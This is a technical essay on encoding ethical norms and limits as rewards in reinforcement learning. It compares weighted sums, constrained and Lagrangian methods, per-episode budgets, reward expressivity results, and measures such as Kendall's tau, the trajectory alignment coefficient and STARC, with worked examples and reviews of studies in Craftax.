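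The second experiment tested a contrary-to-duty norm. Bandits attack the merchant in dangerous areas, and it can fight, try to escape or give up its goods. The primary norm was to stay out of these areas, and the secondary norm was to give up the goods if attacked there. The researchers made the merchant keep moving towards the market so that it couldn't stay near home. The penalties were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for resisting the bandits. The merchant handed over its goods in the first area, which it couldn't avoid, and stayed out of the second. A small penalty for entering was probably enough because a merchant that obeys the secondary norm also loses its goods when attacked.

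In the third experiment, the merchant faced a penalty of 88.1 for taking wood, but after 15 steps it received permission to take some if it had none. The permission worked as a reward of 88.1 that cancelled the penalty. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then left the others alone.

Because the agent keeps a separate estimate for each norm, designers can switch norms on and off without retraining the agent, though they may need to solve the linear program again. The guarantee may not hold for the new set of norms, because each estimate predicts what will happen if the agent keeps following the policy it learned under the old ones, and that policy may no longer be the best.

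The method needs a lot of computation even for small problems. Finding the two penalties for the conflicting norms took about two and a half hours and, according to the 2026 follow-up by Neufeld and colleagues, up to 256 GB of memory. In the follow-up, they search for penalties by training agents with many combinations and scoring the results. The score multiplies compliance with each norm by a power of b, but they deliberately chose a small b (10) so that a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm can make up for slightly more violations of a higher-ranked one.

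In one of the follow-up's Pac-Man tests, the agent had a duty to eat a ghost early in the game, a lower-ranked ban on eating ghosts, and a duty to pause for a turn after breaking the ban. Agents trained with PPO broke the first duty in about 3% of games and ate 1.10 ghosts per game, close to the one ghost that duty requires. They failed to pause about three times in 1,000 games.

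## Orderings that no fixed weight reproduces

Suppose the delivery robot has three routes through a larger garden. Route A is quick but crushes ten plants, route B is slower and crushes five, and route C is the slowest and crushes none. Measured relative to route C, their task and ethical values are (10, −10), (4, −5) and (0, 0). Designers who want a compromise might rank route B first, but no weight gives it the highest score.

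| Weight | Route A | Route B | Route C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 | A |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | A and C tie |
| 1.1 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 | C |
| 1.5 | −5 | −3.5 | 0 | C |

Route B outscores C only at weights below 4/5 = 0.8, and it outscores A only at weights above 6/5 = 1.2. As the weight rises past 1, the robot switches from the most harmful route straight to the harmless one.

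A robot that tosses a coin to choose between routes A and C has the values (5, −5). On average it does as much harm as route B and earns one more task point, so it outscores B by 1 at every weight. Its score is the average of A's and C's, so at each weight at least one of those routes also outscores B. If B earned 6 task points instead of 4, it would outscore the coin toss and be the best route at weights between 0.8 and 1.2.

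Designers can have good reasons to want B anyway. The coin-tossing robot crushes ten plants on half of its trips, while a robot on route B never crushes more than five. If the garden recovers from losing five plants at once but not from losing ten, the coin toss cannot replace B, even though the coin toss has better averages.

### A budget for average harm

Designers can limit the harm directly instead of choosing a weight. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected totals of other rewards within set limits. In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári suggests that most problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with several objectives.

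Suppose the designers allow the robot to crush an average of at most five plants per trip, so it must maximise V0 subject to Ve ≥ −5. If it takes route A with probability p and route C otherwise, then V0 = 10p and Ve = −10p, so p can be at most ½. The best policy within this limit is to choose A or C with equal probability, which earns an average of 5 task points, one more than route B.

No weight singles out this policy. The weighted score of a mixture is

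10p − w·10p = 10p·(1 − w)

The best choice is p = 1 when the weight is below 1 and p = 0 when it is above 1. At exactly 1, every mixture scores zero, so a robot that always takes route A, at twice the budget, scores the same as one that takes it half the time.

If the budget is zero, C is the only policy within it, and any weight above 1 selects C. The argument that eliminates unethical policies one at a time covers this case. The difficulty arises when the budget falls between the ethical values of two neighbouring policies on the convex hull, as −5 falls between −10 and 0.

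Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace the conflict to two axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers one option to another must still prefer it after both are mixed in equal proportions with the same third option. An average budget violates this axiom. Route C ranks above route A because A exceeds the budget. Mixing A half and half with C gives the coin toss, which earns 5 task points and stays within the budget. Mixing C with itself gives C, which earns nothing, so the mixture of A and C ranks above it.

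The continuity axiom requires that if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, some mixture of X and Z ties with Y. With the budget, the coin toss ranks above C, and C ranks above A. But mixing even a little of A into the coin toss exceeds the budget and drops the mixture below C, so no mixture of the two ties with C. Weighted sums of expected values satisfy both axioms, so they can't reproduce this ordering.

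Replacing the weighted sum with a different reward on the current state and action doesn't help either. Skalse and Abate prove that if any such reward reproduces an ordering that depends only on the values of some given rewards, then a weighted sum of the given rewards does too. This is because a policy's value under any reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If that value depends on V0 and Ve alone, it must be a linear function of those two.

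The theorem implies that no reward can reproduce a ranking based on a budget, the worst of several values, or the number of targets met, except in special cases such as a budget that every policy meets. A reward that doesn't reproduce the whole ranking might still make the right policy optimal. In the coin toss example, though, no reward can make the coin toss the only optimal policy, because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

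### Lagrangian methods

The usual way to train an agent within a budget is to let the weight change during training. The designers form the Lagrangian

V0 + λ·(Ve + 5)

where λ, the multiplier, does the work of a weight. For a fixed λ, this ranks policies exactly as V0 + λ·Ve does. After each round of training, the algorithm raises λ if the agent exceeded the budget and lowers it if the agent stayed under:

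λ ← max(0, λ − η·(Ve + 5))

The step size η controls how fast λ moves. Suppose η is 0.04 and λ starts at 0.9. The robot takes route A, exceeds the budget by 5, and λ rises to 1.1. The robot then takes route C, stays 5 under the budget, and λ falls back to 0.9. This cycle repeats forever. Over many rounds the robot crushes an average of five plants and earns an average of 5 task points per trip, which is exactly right. But if the designers stop training and keep the latest policy, they get either A, which does twice the permitted harm, or C, which earns no task points.

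The method finds the right weight. The maximum of the Lagrangian is 10 − 5λ when λ is below 1 and 5λ when it is above. This maximum is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 5, the task value of the best policy within the budget. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out that knowing this weight may reveal almost nothing about the right policy. The right policy maximises the Lagrangian at that weight, but many wrong ones may too.

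Their example is an agent that must monitor two regions. From a base, it can move to either region, and from a region it can stay put or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. It can achieve this by choosing each move with a fair coin, which splits its time equally among the three places. Suppose instead that the reward gives time at the base a weight of 1 and time in each region its own fixed weight. If both region weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which is the maximum possible. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal.

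When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained agents on this problem, the probability of staying in the first region kept jumping between 0 and 1. With a standard method that adjusts the policy and the multiplier together, the multiplier crossed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000 because the agent had to relearn what to do.

Their remedy is to keep updating the multiplier after training, while the agent works. They first train one policy that takes the multiplier as an input, so that it learns the best response to any weight. The multiplier then tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. They prove that if some policy satisfies every requirement by some margin, the agent meets all of them in the long run with probability 1 and comes close to the best attainable task value. In a larger test, the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and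 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

Another remedy is to save the policies from every round and pick one at random for each trip. For the robot, this recovers the coin toss between A and C, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical for large neural networks because it requires storing every policy. Under either remedy, the robot may still crush ten plants on one trip as long as it crushes none on another.

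### Vamplew's objection

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues argued in *Human-Aligned Artificial Intelligence Is a Multiobjective Problem* (2018) that ethical, legal and safety constraints compete with an agent's other objectives in ways that a linear score can't handle. Route B and the average budget support this claim. The objection needs qualifying when people take it to cover strict priorities too, as they often do.

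If ethics comes strictly first, designers need only a large enough weight. *VSPO* (2026), a paper on controlling the behaviour of trained agents, proves that the threshold for a finite list of options is the largest ratio of task advantage to ethical shortfall, the same as in the elimination argument. For the three routes, the ratios are 10/10 for A and 4/5 for B, so any weight above 1 selects C.

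A single score can reproduce an entire strict ranking of rules if each rule's cost is a whole number with a known maximum. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives each rule its own block of binary digits in the score. If the less important cost runs from 0 to 7, it needs three digits, so the more important cost is multiplied by eight. One extra unit of the more important cost then adds 8 to the score, while reducing the less important cost can subtract at most 7.

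The maximum matters because, if the less important cost could be any whole number, a large enough saving would outweigh any fixed weight. A single score could still reproduce the ordering, as *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) notes for whole-number costs in general, but it would have to be non-linear. Debreu proved that no score of any form works for continuous costs, and the same paper concludes from this that algorithms relying on a single cost can't properly model strict priorities. That conclusion is correct for ranking every option but too strong for choosing the best one. If a robot can mix the three routes in any proportion, the possible values are continuous, yet any weight above 1 still makes C its only best choice.

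Vamplew and colleagues' objection therefore applies most strongly to designers who would accept some harm up to a limit. Designers who would accept no harm can often use a weighted sum, provided that a sufficient weight exists and isn't too large to train with.

### Average outcomes and single episodes

Route B ranks below the coin toss when the designers judge the robot by its averages. Suppose they instead judge each trip separately. A trip earns its task value if the robot crushes at most five plants, and zero if it crushes more.

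| Policy | Average task value | Average plants crushed | Average of the trip scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Always B | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Route B now ranks first. A weighted sum gives the same result whether episodes are scored before or after averaging, so no weight can express a limit that applies to every trip.

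A limit of this kind creates a difficulty for training, because the cost of crushing one more plant depends on how many the robot has already crushed. The solution is to add the episode's running totals to the state and to pay the agent, at each step, the change in its score. If u is the score and R1, R2 and so on are the running totals, the payments add up to

[u(R1) − u(0)] + [u(R2) − u(R1)] + … + [u(RT) − u(R(T−1))] = u(RT) − u(0)

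The intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, but here the final score remains, so the agent maximises the expected score of an episode. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses a related method, which tracks accumulated costs in the state and penalises every episode whose total exceeds a limit; an infinite penalty would forbid such episodes.

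### Four training methods in Craftax

Singh and colleagues tested whether the difference matters for trained agents. Their August 2026 study compares four ways of discouraging violations in the survival game Craftax:

- Fixed penalties of 10 points per violation. In one version the episode also ends at the first violation, in another at the fourth, and in a third it continues.
- Weighted sums with five different weights on the penalty.
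- A Lagrangian method with an average budget of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 violations per episode.
- A per-episode score, under which the game reward counts only if the episode stays within a budget of violations.

The per-episode score multiplies the episode's game reward by a factor that falls steeply from about 1 to about 0 once the agent exceeds its violation budget, then subtracts a penalty for each violation. With a budget of one violation and a penalty of 1 point, an episode with a game reward of 34 points scores 34 with no violations, about 32.9 with one and about −1.9 with two. Singh and colleagues also tried a learned version of this score.

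The study included 183 training runs, of which 129 covered the four methods and an agent with no ethical term. The other 54 tested further budgets, a control and a discount factor of 1. Each run lasted a billion steps, and the researchers ran every setting with three random seeds. They tested the trained agents in a version of the game that counted violations without penalising them or ending the episode, using about 2,400 complete episodes per setting.

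The methods had nearly the same average results. An agent with no ethical term earned 37.05 points per episode and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Reducing such killings almost to zero lowered the average score by between 5 and 6 points under every method. The methods differed when Singh and colleagues compared agents with similar average rewards episode by episode. The table gives their results for the rule against killing harmless creatures.

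| Method | Average game reward | Episodes with any killing | Episodes with more than one | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode score, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 48% or 56% (the paper gives both) | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the per-episode score never killed three or more creatures in an episode, while the weighted-sum (Lagrangian) agent did so in 1.7% of episodes. On average, the per-episode agent scored 2.9 points less than the unconstrained agent and the Lagrangian agent scored 2.7 points less, a difference well within the margin of error.

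The contrast with the weighted sum is less striking than it looks, because the agents had similar rewards but different numbers of violations. The shares of episodes with one, two and three killings imply that the weighted-sum agent killed about 0.9 creatures per episode, and the other two about 0.5. With all the methods, more reward comes with more killing, so the weighted-sum agent's slightly higher reward is a reason to expect a worse record. Singh and colleagues instead say that the higher reward makes the comparison favourable to the weighted sum. A weight of 0.1 also reduces the penalty to 1 point, less than the roughly 2.5 points that a killing was worth to the agent. Another weight gave an average reward of 32.9 and only 1.18 killings in the worst tenth of episodes.

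The comparison with the Lagrangian method is fairer because those two agents had almost the same averages. The per-episode score reduced the share of episodes over the limit from 1.3% to 0.4%, a small improvement. The Lagrangian agent's final policy also came close to its average budget of 0.5, so the endless swinging between extremes that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe doesn't always happen in practice.

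Singh and colleagues tested whether the per-episode agent did better only because it could see its running totals by giving the same information to agents trained on a weighted sum. One such agent, with an average reward of 32.5, averaged 1.12 killings in its worst tenth of episodes, about the same as an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a similar reward. The per-episode agent's advantage therefore seems to come from its score rather than from seeing the totals.

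Raising the per-episode budget from one killing to two and then four did not increase the game reward (34.15, 34.00 and 33.24), but it raised the worst-tenth average from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10. Singh and colleagues infer that the first killing accounts for most of the temptation.

The results for the other two rules are harder to use. For the limit on harvesting wood, the per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes and the Lagrangian agent in 55%. In their worst tenth of episodes, they averaged 1.14 and 3.73 violations. The per-episode agent's figures can't describe a single set of episodes, because if 10% had two or more violations, the worst tenth would average at least 2. They may be averages over separate training runs, one of which failed. The results for the rule against killing hostile creatures from a distance are uninformative, because even the unconstrained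 agent almost never broke it.

Singh and colleagues argue that ethical limits should apply to each episode because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. They accept averages for things like power consumption, where savings at one time offset excess at another. But if harm is permanent, that is a reason to count all of it, which an average does. If every creature's death is equally bad, two deaths in one episode are as bad as two deaths spread over two episodes. An agent that kills one creature in every episode is then worse than one that kills three in every tenth episode, because over ten episodes it kills ten creatures rather than three. Yet only the first agent stays within a limit of one death per episode. A limit on each episode makes sense when concentrated harm is worse than the same harm spread out, as in the garden that can't recover from losing ten plants, or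 when each episode affects a different person, who has a separate claim to protection.

### Rewards that depend only on the current step

Per-episode limits need a memory of what the agent has already done, and so do some much simpler instructions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that should always move in the same direction on a grid, where the state records only the agent's position. Any direction will do, so the four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down.

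Suppose the agent may start on any square, and a reward makes it optimal to move forever in any one of the four directions. Since always moving left is optimal from every square, moving left must be a best action on every square, and the same is true of the other three directions. Every action is then a best action everywhere, so an agent that zigzags at random is also optimal. Therefore, no reward that depends only on the current position and move can make all four straight-line policies optimal without making the random zigzag optimal too.

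If the designers know where the agent will start, they can work around this by rewarding upward moves on the squares directly above the start, rightward moves on the squares to its right, and so on. The agent's position then shows which direction it chose. Abel and colleagues would still count the task as impossible, because they require every unacceptable policy, even one that would misbehave only on squares the agent never reaches, to score lower than the acceptable ones. Bowling and colleagues reasonably reply that nobody has a reason to prefer one of two policies with identical outcomes.

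A second example from Abel and colleagues has no such workaround, and it can describe a simple kind of fairness. A robot gives one treat a day to either Ann or Ben, and the state records only whether the day is odd or even. The two fair policies are to give Ann the treat on odd days and Ben on even days, or the reverse. Each policy's value is the sum of what it earns on odd days and what it earns on even days. The values of the two fair policies therefore have the same total as those of the two unfair policies, "always Ann" and "always Ben", because each pair includes each person once on odd days and once on even days. No reward can make both fair policies score higher than both unfair ones.

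Limits on several rewards are more expressive. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the same abstract problem with an upper and a lower limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, Ben's discounted total of treats is 0 if the robot always chooses Ann, 10 if it always chooses Ben, and about 4.7 or 5.3 under the two fair policies. Of these four policies, only the fair ones meet a requirement that the total be between 2 and 8. Miura proves that such limits can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from all other deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. However, a robot that tosses a coin every day also satisfies the limits, with an expected total of 5, even though it will sometimes give Ann nothing for a week.

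Abel and colleagues show that designers can test in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists. Their algorithm compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it by a single action, then uses linear programming to find a reward that ranks them correctly or show that none exists. In tests on small random environments with randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, some sets were nearly always impossible to express, and the proportion of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

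### When memory helps

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests that a negative result from this test can mean the state leaves out something the task depends on. Adding the agent's previous move to the state fixes the grid example, because a reward of 1 for each repeated move then makes exactly the straight paths optimal. In the treats example, the state needs to record who received yesterday's treat, so that the robot can earn a point whenever it chooses the other person.

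Bowling and colleagues explain when such repairs are possible. If preferences over whole histories, including random mixtures of them, are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and continuity, then every history has a score, and the reward for a step can be the change in score that the step brings. This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. A reward that depends only on the current step requires a fifth condition, that putting the same step in front of two histories may weaken the preference between them by a fixed factor but may not reverse it. They have checked this theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The treats example violates the fifth condition, because the better choice for the second treat is whichever of Ann and Ben did not get the first.

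Adding memory to the state also makes it possible to express some attitudes to risk as a reward. A designer might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no reward that depends only on the current state and action has totals that match a standard risk-averse score of another reward's totals across all possible histories. If the state includes the running total, the reward at each step can be the change in that score. With discounting, the state must also record how much time has passed.

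Adding memory enlarges the state space. In the grid, recording the previous move multiplies the number of states by up to five, because that move can be any of four directions, or none at the start. Recording the whole history is usually impractical. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an early algorithm that adds memory automatically for rewards written in temporal logic, and restraining bolts use automata for the same purpose.

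Memory within an episode doesn't repair orderings that violate independence or continuity. A budget for average harm depends on probabilities across trips, which a record of the current trip doesn't contain. Memory also can't improve the best result within such a budget, because, as *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular* (2025) notes, randomized policies without memory are sufficient for ordinary discounted constraints. The running multiplier of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues helps because it carries a record from one trip to the next, which lets the robot alternate between routes A and C. A strict ranking of all random mixtures violates continuity, and for such preferences *Beyond Scalar Rewards* replaces the single reward with an ordered pair.

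Other instructions depend on what the agent could do, even if it never does it. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". A full record of the robot's past doesn't show whether a slope ahead is too steep to climb back up. If the designers know the garden completely, they can penalise entering any place from which the robot couldn't get back to the gate. Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward exists for each known environment, but that no single reward works in all of them if the instruction really depends on the surroundings. A penalty for rolling down the slope would be wrong in a second garden where a ramp leads back up.

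## Checking the ethical term against the judgments behind it

A large enough weight makes an agent follow the ethical term's ranking of policies, so raising the weight can't correct a mistake in that ranking. Discounting can introduce such a mistake even when designers have listed the right violations. Suppose the delivery robot must crush either one plant now or two plants ten steps later. With a penalty of 1 per plant and a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted penalty is 1 for the first option and 2 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.70 for the second, so the robot crushes two plants instead of one. Raising the weight doesn't change this choice, because it multiplies both penalties by the same number.

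With this discount factor, two later violations receive a smaller total penalty than one immediate violation once the delay reaches 7 steps, or 69 steps with a factor of 0.99. A policy that commits no violations still has the best ethical value, because its total penalty is zero with or without discounting. The distortion matters when some violation is unavoidable, or when training stops at an imperfect policy.

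Designers who want every violation to count equally can cancel the discount by setting the penalty for a violation at step t to 1/γ^t. At step ten, the penalty for each plant is then 2.87, which the discount reduces to 1. For this to work, the state has to include the time step, and episodes need a maximum length, since otherwise the penalties grow without limit.

The Craftax study by Singh and colleagues illustrates how hard it is to predict the effect of discounting on a trained agent. They score each episode on undiscounted totals but trained most agents with a discount factor of 0.99. Compared with a factor of 1, this discounting lowered game reward by about 3 points under the rule against killing harmless creatures, with no change in compliance, but it improved the results under the limit on harvesting wood.

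### Rescaling and shifting the penalties

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* proves that multiplying every penalty by the same positive number leaves the set of ethical policies unchanged, because the policies' ethical values stay in the same order. However, it divides every threshold for the weight by that number. For the robot that starts at either of two gates, making the penalty ten times larger lowers the threshold from 6.88 to 0.69, so a weight of 1 becomes sufficient.

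Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a medical drone should lose 10 points for a one-minute delay rather than 50. If delay is the only violation, the question is how much weight to give the ethical term, but with several kinds of violation it becomes an ethical question. In another of their examples, a car loses 10 points for a collision and 50 for a collision involving a child, which makes five ordinary collisions as bad as one involving a child. Changing only one of these penalties changes that judgment.

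Programmers usually set rewards and penalties by trial and error. Rigley and colleagues cite published penalties for car collisions that range from −10 to −1000, and propose taking the values from models that experts in the relevant field already use. They report that this worked better than hand-set rewards in simulations of drones delivering disaster aid, crossing a game reserve and carrying a defibrillator.

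Such models still leave ethical judgments to the designer. For disaster aid, Rigley and colleagues multiply a model's predictions of deaths, people affected and financial damage, because they consider the three equally important. Halving the predicted deaths therefore lowers the product as much as halving the predicted damage.

They also subtract a constant from the result at every step, to stop the drone from circling over areas in great need. Unlike rescaling, this can change the order of policies, because longer routes have the constant subtracted more times. At the garden gate, crossing the flower bed takes one step and has an ethical value of −0.5, while the path takes two steps and has a value of 0. Subtracting 1 at every step changes these values to −1.5 and −1.9. The ethical term now ranks the bed above the path, and no positive weight can make the robot take the path.

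### Comparing rankings

To find such mistakes, designers need to compare the ranking that a reward gives with people's judgments. A common measure is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

It is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, adapted this measure to rewards under the name trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is a record of what an agent did in one episode. People compare pairs of trajectories, or pairs of random mixtures of them, and the coefficient measures how well the reward's discounted totals agree with their choices:

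(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)·(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order under the reward and in people's judgments, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in people's judgments.

In an example from the paper, a car earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected total of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though a person would probably prefer the parked car. The other five pairs of policies are in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The designers could correct the misordered pair by making the penalty for a crash larger than 90.

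Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, as long as both sides of each comparison have the same distribution of start states. The discount factor can change it, so designers can use the coefficient to catch the discounting mistake by asking people to compare one violation now with two violations ten steps later.

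Two small studies suggest that the coefficient helps people design rewards. In the first, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a simple grid game. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. The "expert" ranking in this study came from the game's performance measure, not from a person.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, using one researcher's judgments of video clips. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time otherwise. With groups of only six and five people, the size of this gap is very uncertain. Neither study involved ethical judgments.

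### Distances between reward functions

An ethical term that ranks a few outcomes correctly may still rank risks incorrectly. Suppose designers consider a person's broken leg ten times as bad as a crushed plant, so they intend penalties of 0 for no harm, 1 for the plant and 10 for the leg. If the ethical term uses 0, 1 and 2 instead, it ranks the three outcomes correctly. But a 30% risk of a broken leg then has an expected penalty of 0.6, less than the 1 for certainly crushing a plant, although the intended penalties would make it 3. Kendall's tau detects this mistake only if the comparison includes the risky option.

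Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, instead compare the reward functions themselves. Simply measuring how far apart the numbers are would be misleading. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its numbers greatly but not its ranking, while two very small rewards with opposite signs are close together and rank all policies in opposite orders. STARC therefore removes the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies before it measures distance:

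1. Replace the reward for each state s and action a with E[ R − V(s) + γ·V(next state) ], where V is the expected total of the reward R under some fixed policy.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

The first step cancels potential-based shaping. Shaping adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers V by Φ in every state, so the two changes offset each other. Averaging over the next state also removes differences between rewards that have the same average for each action. Skalse and colleagues prove that the final distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

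For a single decision, if the fixed policy chooses among the available actions at random, the first step subtracts their average reward. The table uses half the straight-line distance in the third step, which gives a scale from 0 to 1.

| Penalties for no harm, plant and leg | Rank agreement with 0, 1, 10 | STARC distance from 0, 1, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.21 |
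| 0, 1, 1 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Rank agreement is perfect in the first two rows, but only the term in the first row also ranks all risks correctly. The term in the third row gives every violation the same penalty, as several of the ethical rewards described earlier do.

A distance of 1 means that two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives 0.5 as the distance between unrelated rewards. With straight-line distance, however, the figure should be about 0.71, because two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart and the distance is half of that. By that standard, the term in the last row is almost unrelated to the intended one.

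Skalse and colleagues also prove that when the distance is small, an agent that moves to a policy with a higher score under one reward can lose only a little value under the other, and that when the distance is large, some such move loses a lot of value. They show that EPIC, an earlier distance that ignores how the environment works, provides neither of these guarantees. In their experiments, STARC distances tracked the worst possible loss more closely than EPIC did.

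STARC needs a second reward to compare with, but designers who could write down the correct reward would use it directly, and no reward can represent a strict priority over all random mixtures. STARC is therefore more useful for comparing two proposed ethical terms, or for checking a learned term against a trusted one in a small environment. The trajectory alignment coefficient can be computed from people's judgments alone, but it covers only the behaviour they have judged.

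### When a high average hides the worst error

Suppose a score ranks 100 policies and puts the worst one first, with the other 99 in the right order. There are 4,950 pairs, and only the 99 that include the worst policy are in the wrong order, so

τ = (4,851 − 99) / 4,950 = 0.96

If a score ranks 100 policies correctly except that it puts the worst one first, its Kendall's tau with the correct ranking is 0.96, but an agent that maximises the score adopts the worst policy. A score that puts the right policy first and the other 99 in reverse order has a tau of −0.96, yet training on it produces the policy the designers want, provided that training finds the optimum.

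Small samples make such an error easy to miss. In Muslimani and colleagues' grid game, the coefficient computed from 12 trajectories agreed closely with the one computed from 1,200. But if designers pick 12 of these 100 policies at random to judge, they have an 88% chance of leaving out the misranked one, and the coefficient is then exactly 1. If they include it, the coefficient falls to 0.67. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show different kinds of behaviour, and produced theirs by partly training agents on different rewards.

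Designers can also check the top of the ranking directly by training an agent on the score, asking people to judge what the agent does, and adding those judgments to the comparison. The misordered pair with the largest difference in intended value is more informative than the average over all pairs.

The size of an error also matters when a program learns a reward from judgments. Muslimani and colleagues developed Soft-TAC, a smoothed version of their coefficient, for this kind of learning. For each pair, it passes the difference between the two totals through the function tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. They prove that as the tanh curve becomes steeper, the rewards that score best on Soft-TAC are exactly those that order every judged pair correctly, provided that the judgments contain no errors and the program can represent such a reward.

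Because tanh levels off, one mistaken judgment can't dominate the learning. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the method captured distinct driving styles better than the standard method. For ethical judgments, however, the levelling off is a disadvantage, because strongly favouring a serious harm over a minor one adds little more to the loss than narrowly misranking two trivial harms.

### Judgments missing from the data

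A learned score can match all its data and still be wrong about cases the data don't cover. In their Craftax study, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network to reproduce their rule for comparing episodes. They collected episodes from agents they had already trained, used the rule to label which episode in each pair was better, and fitted the network to the labels.

For the rule against killing hostile creatures from a distance, no episode in the data had more than one violation. The network correctly scored episodes with no violations well above those with one, but it had no examples from which to learn how to rank episodes with more. At a game reward of 40, it scored an episode with three violations at −21.9 and an episode with one at −26.2. An agent that had already committed one violation could therefore raise its score by 4.3 points by committing two more.

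Testing the network on more episodes from the same agents would not have revealed the problem, because none of those episodes had three violations either. For the other two rules, the data included episodes with up to 11 and 26 violations, and the learned score fell with each additional violation, as intended.

Agents trained on the faulty score averaged a game reward of 35.2, compared with 36.7 for agents trained on the hand-written rule. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the reversed ranking. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the faulty score's results had a spread of 4.5 points and agents in this game almost never broke the rule. The reversal itself is clear, and designers could prevent it by adding invented episodes with many violations to the data, or by using a function that must fall with each violation.

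### When the right trade-off varies by situation

Some ethical terms fail because they treat every situation alike. People may accept a small breach of etiquette for an urgent task but refuse to share a confidential document however urgent the request. In *Alignment by Socialization* (November 2026), Brennan, Lo and Zhao study what happens when an agent uses the same two weights in both kinds of situation.

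In their model, an agent chooses between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. Each situation has task stakes T and conduct stakes C, which measure how much each choice matters. The agent completes the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(a·T − b·C))

where a and b are fixed weights. In a numerical example with 144 situations, both kinds of stakes run from 0.25 to 3. When C is below 2, people reward the task more often the further T exceeds C. When C is 2 or more, which covers 60 of the situations, they never reward it.

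The best-fitting weights are a = 2.18 and b = 2.98. The table compares the resulting choices with how often people reward the task.

| Task stakes | Conduct stakes | People reward the task | Agent completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 98% | 97% |
| 1.75 | 1.75 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 64% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0% | 29% |

The agent is too cautious in the second row and breaks an absolute rule in the last two. With C = 2.5, it breaks the rule more often than not once T exceeds 3.4, a threshold Brennan and colleagues call the price of the rule. They prove that even the best weights leave some error when at least one situation has an absolute rule and at least two others involve trade-offs whose stakes aren't proportional to each other.

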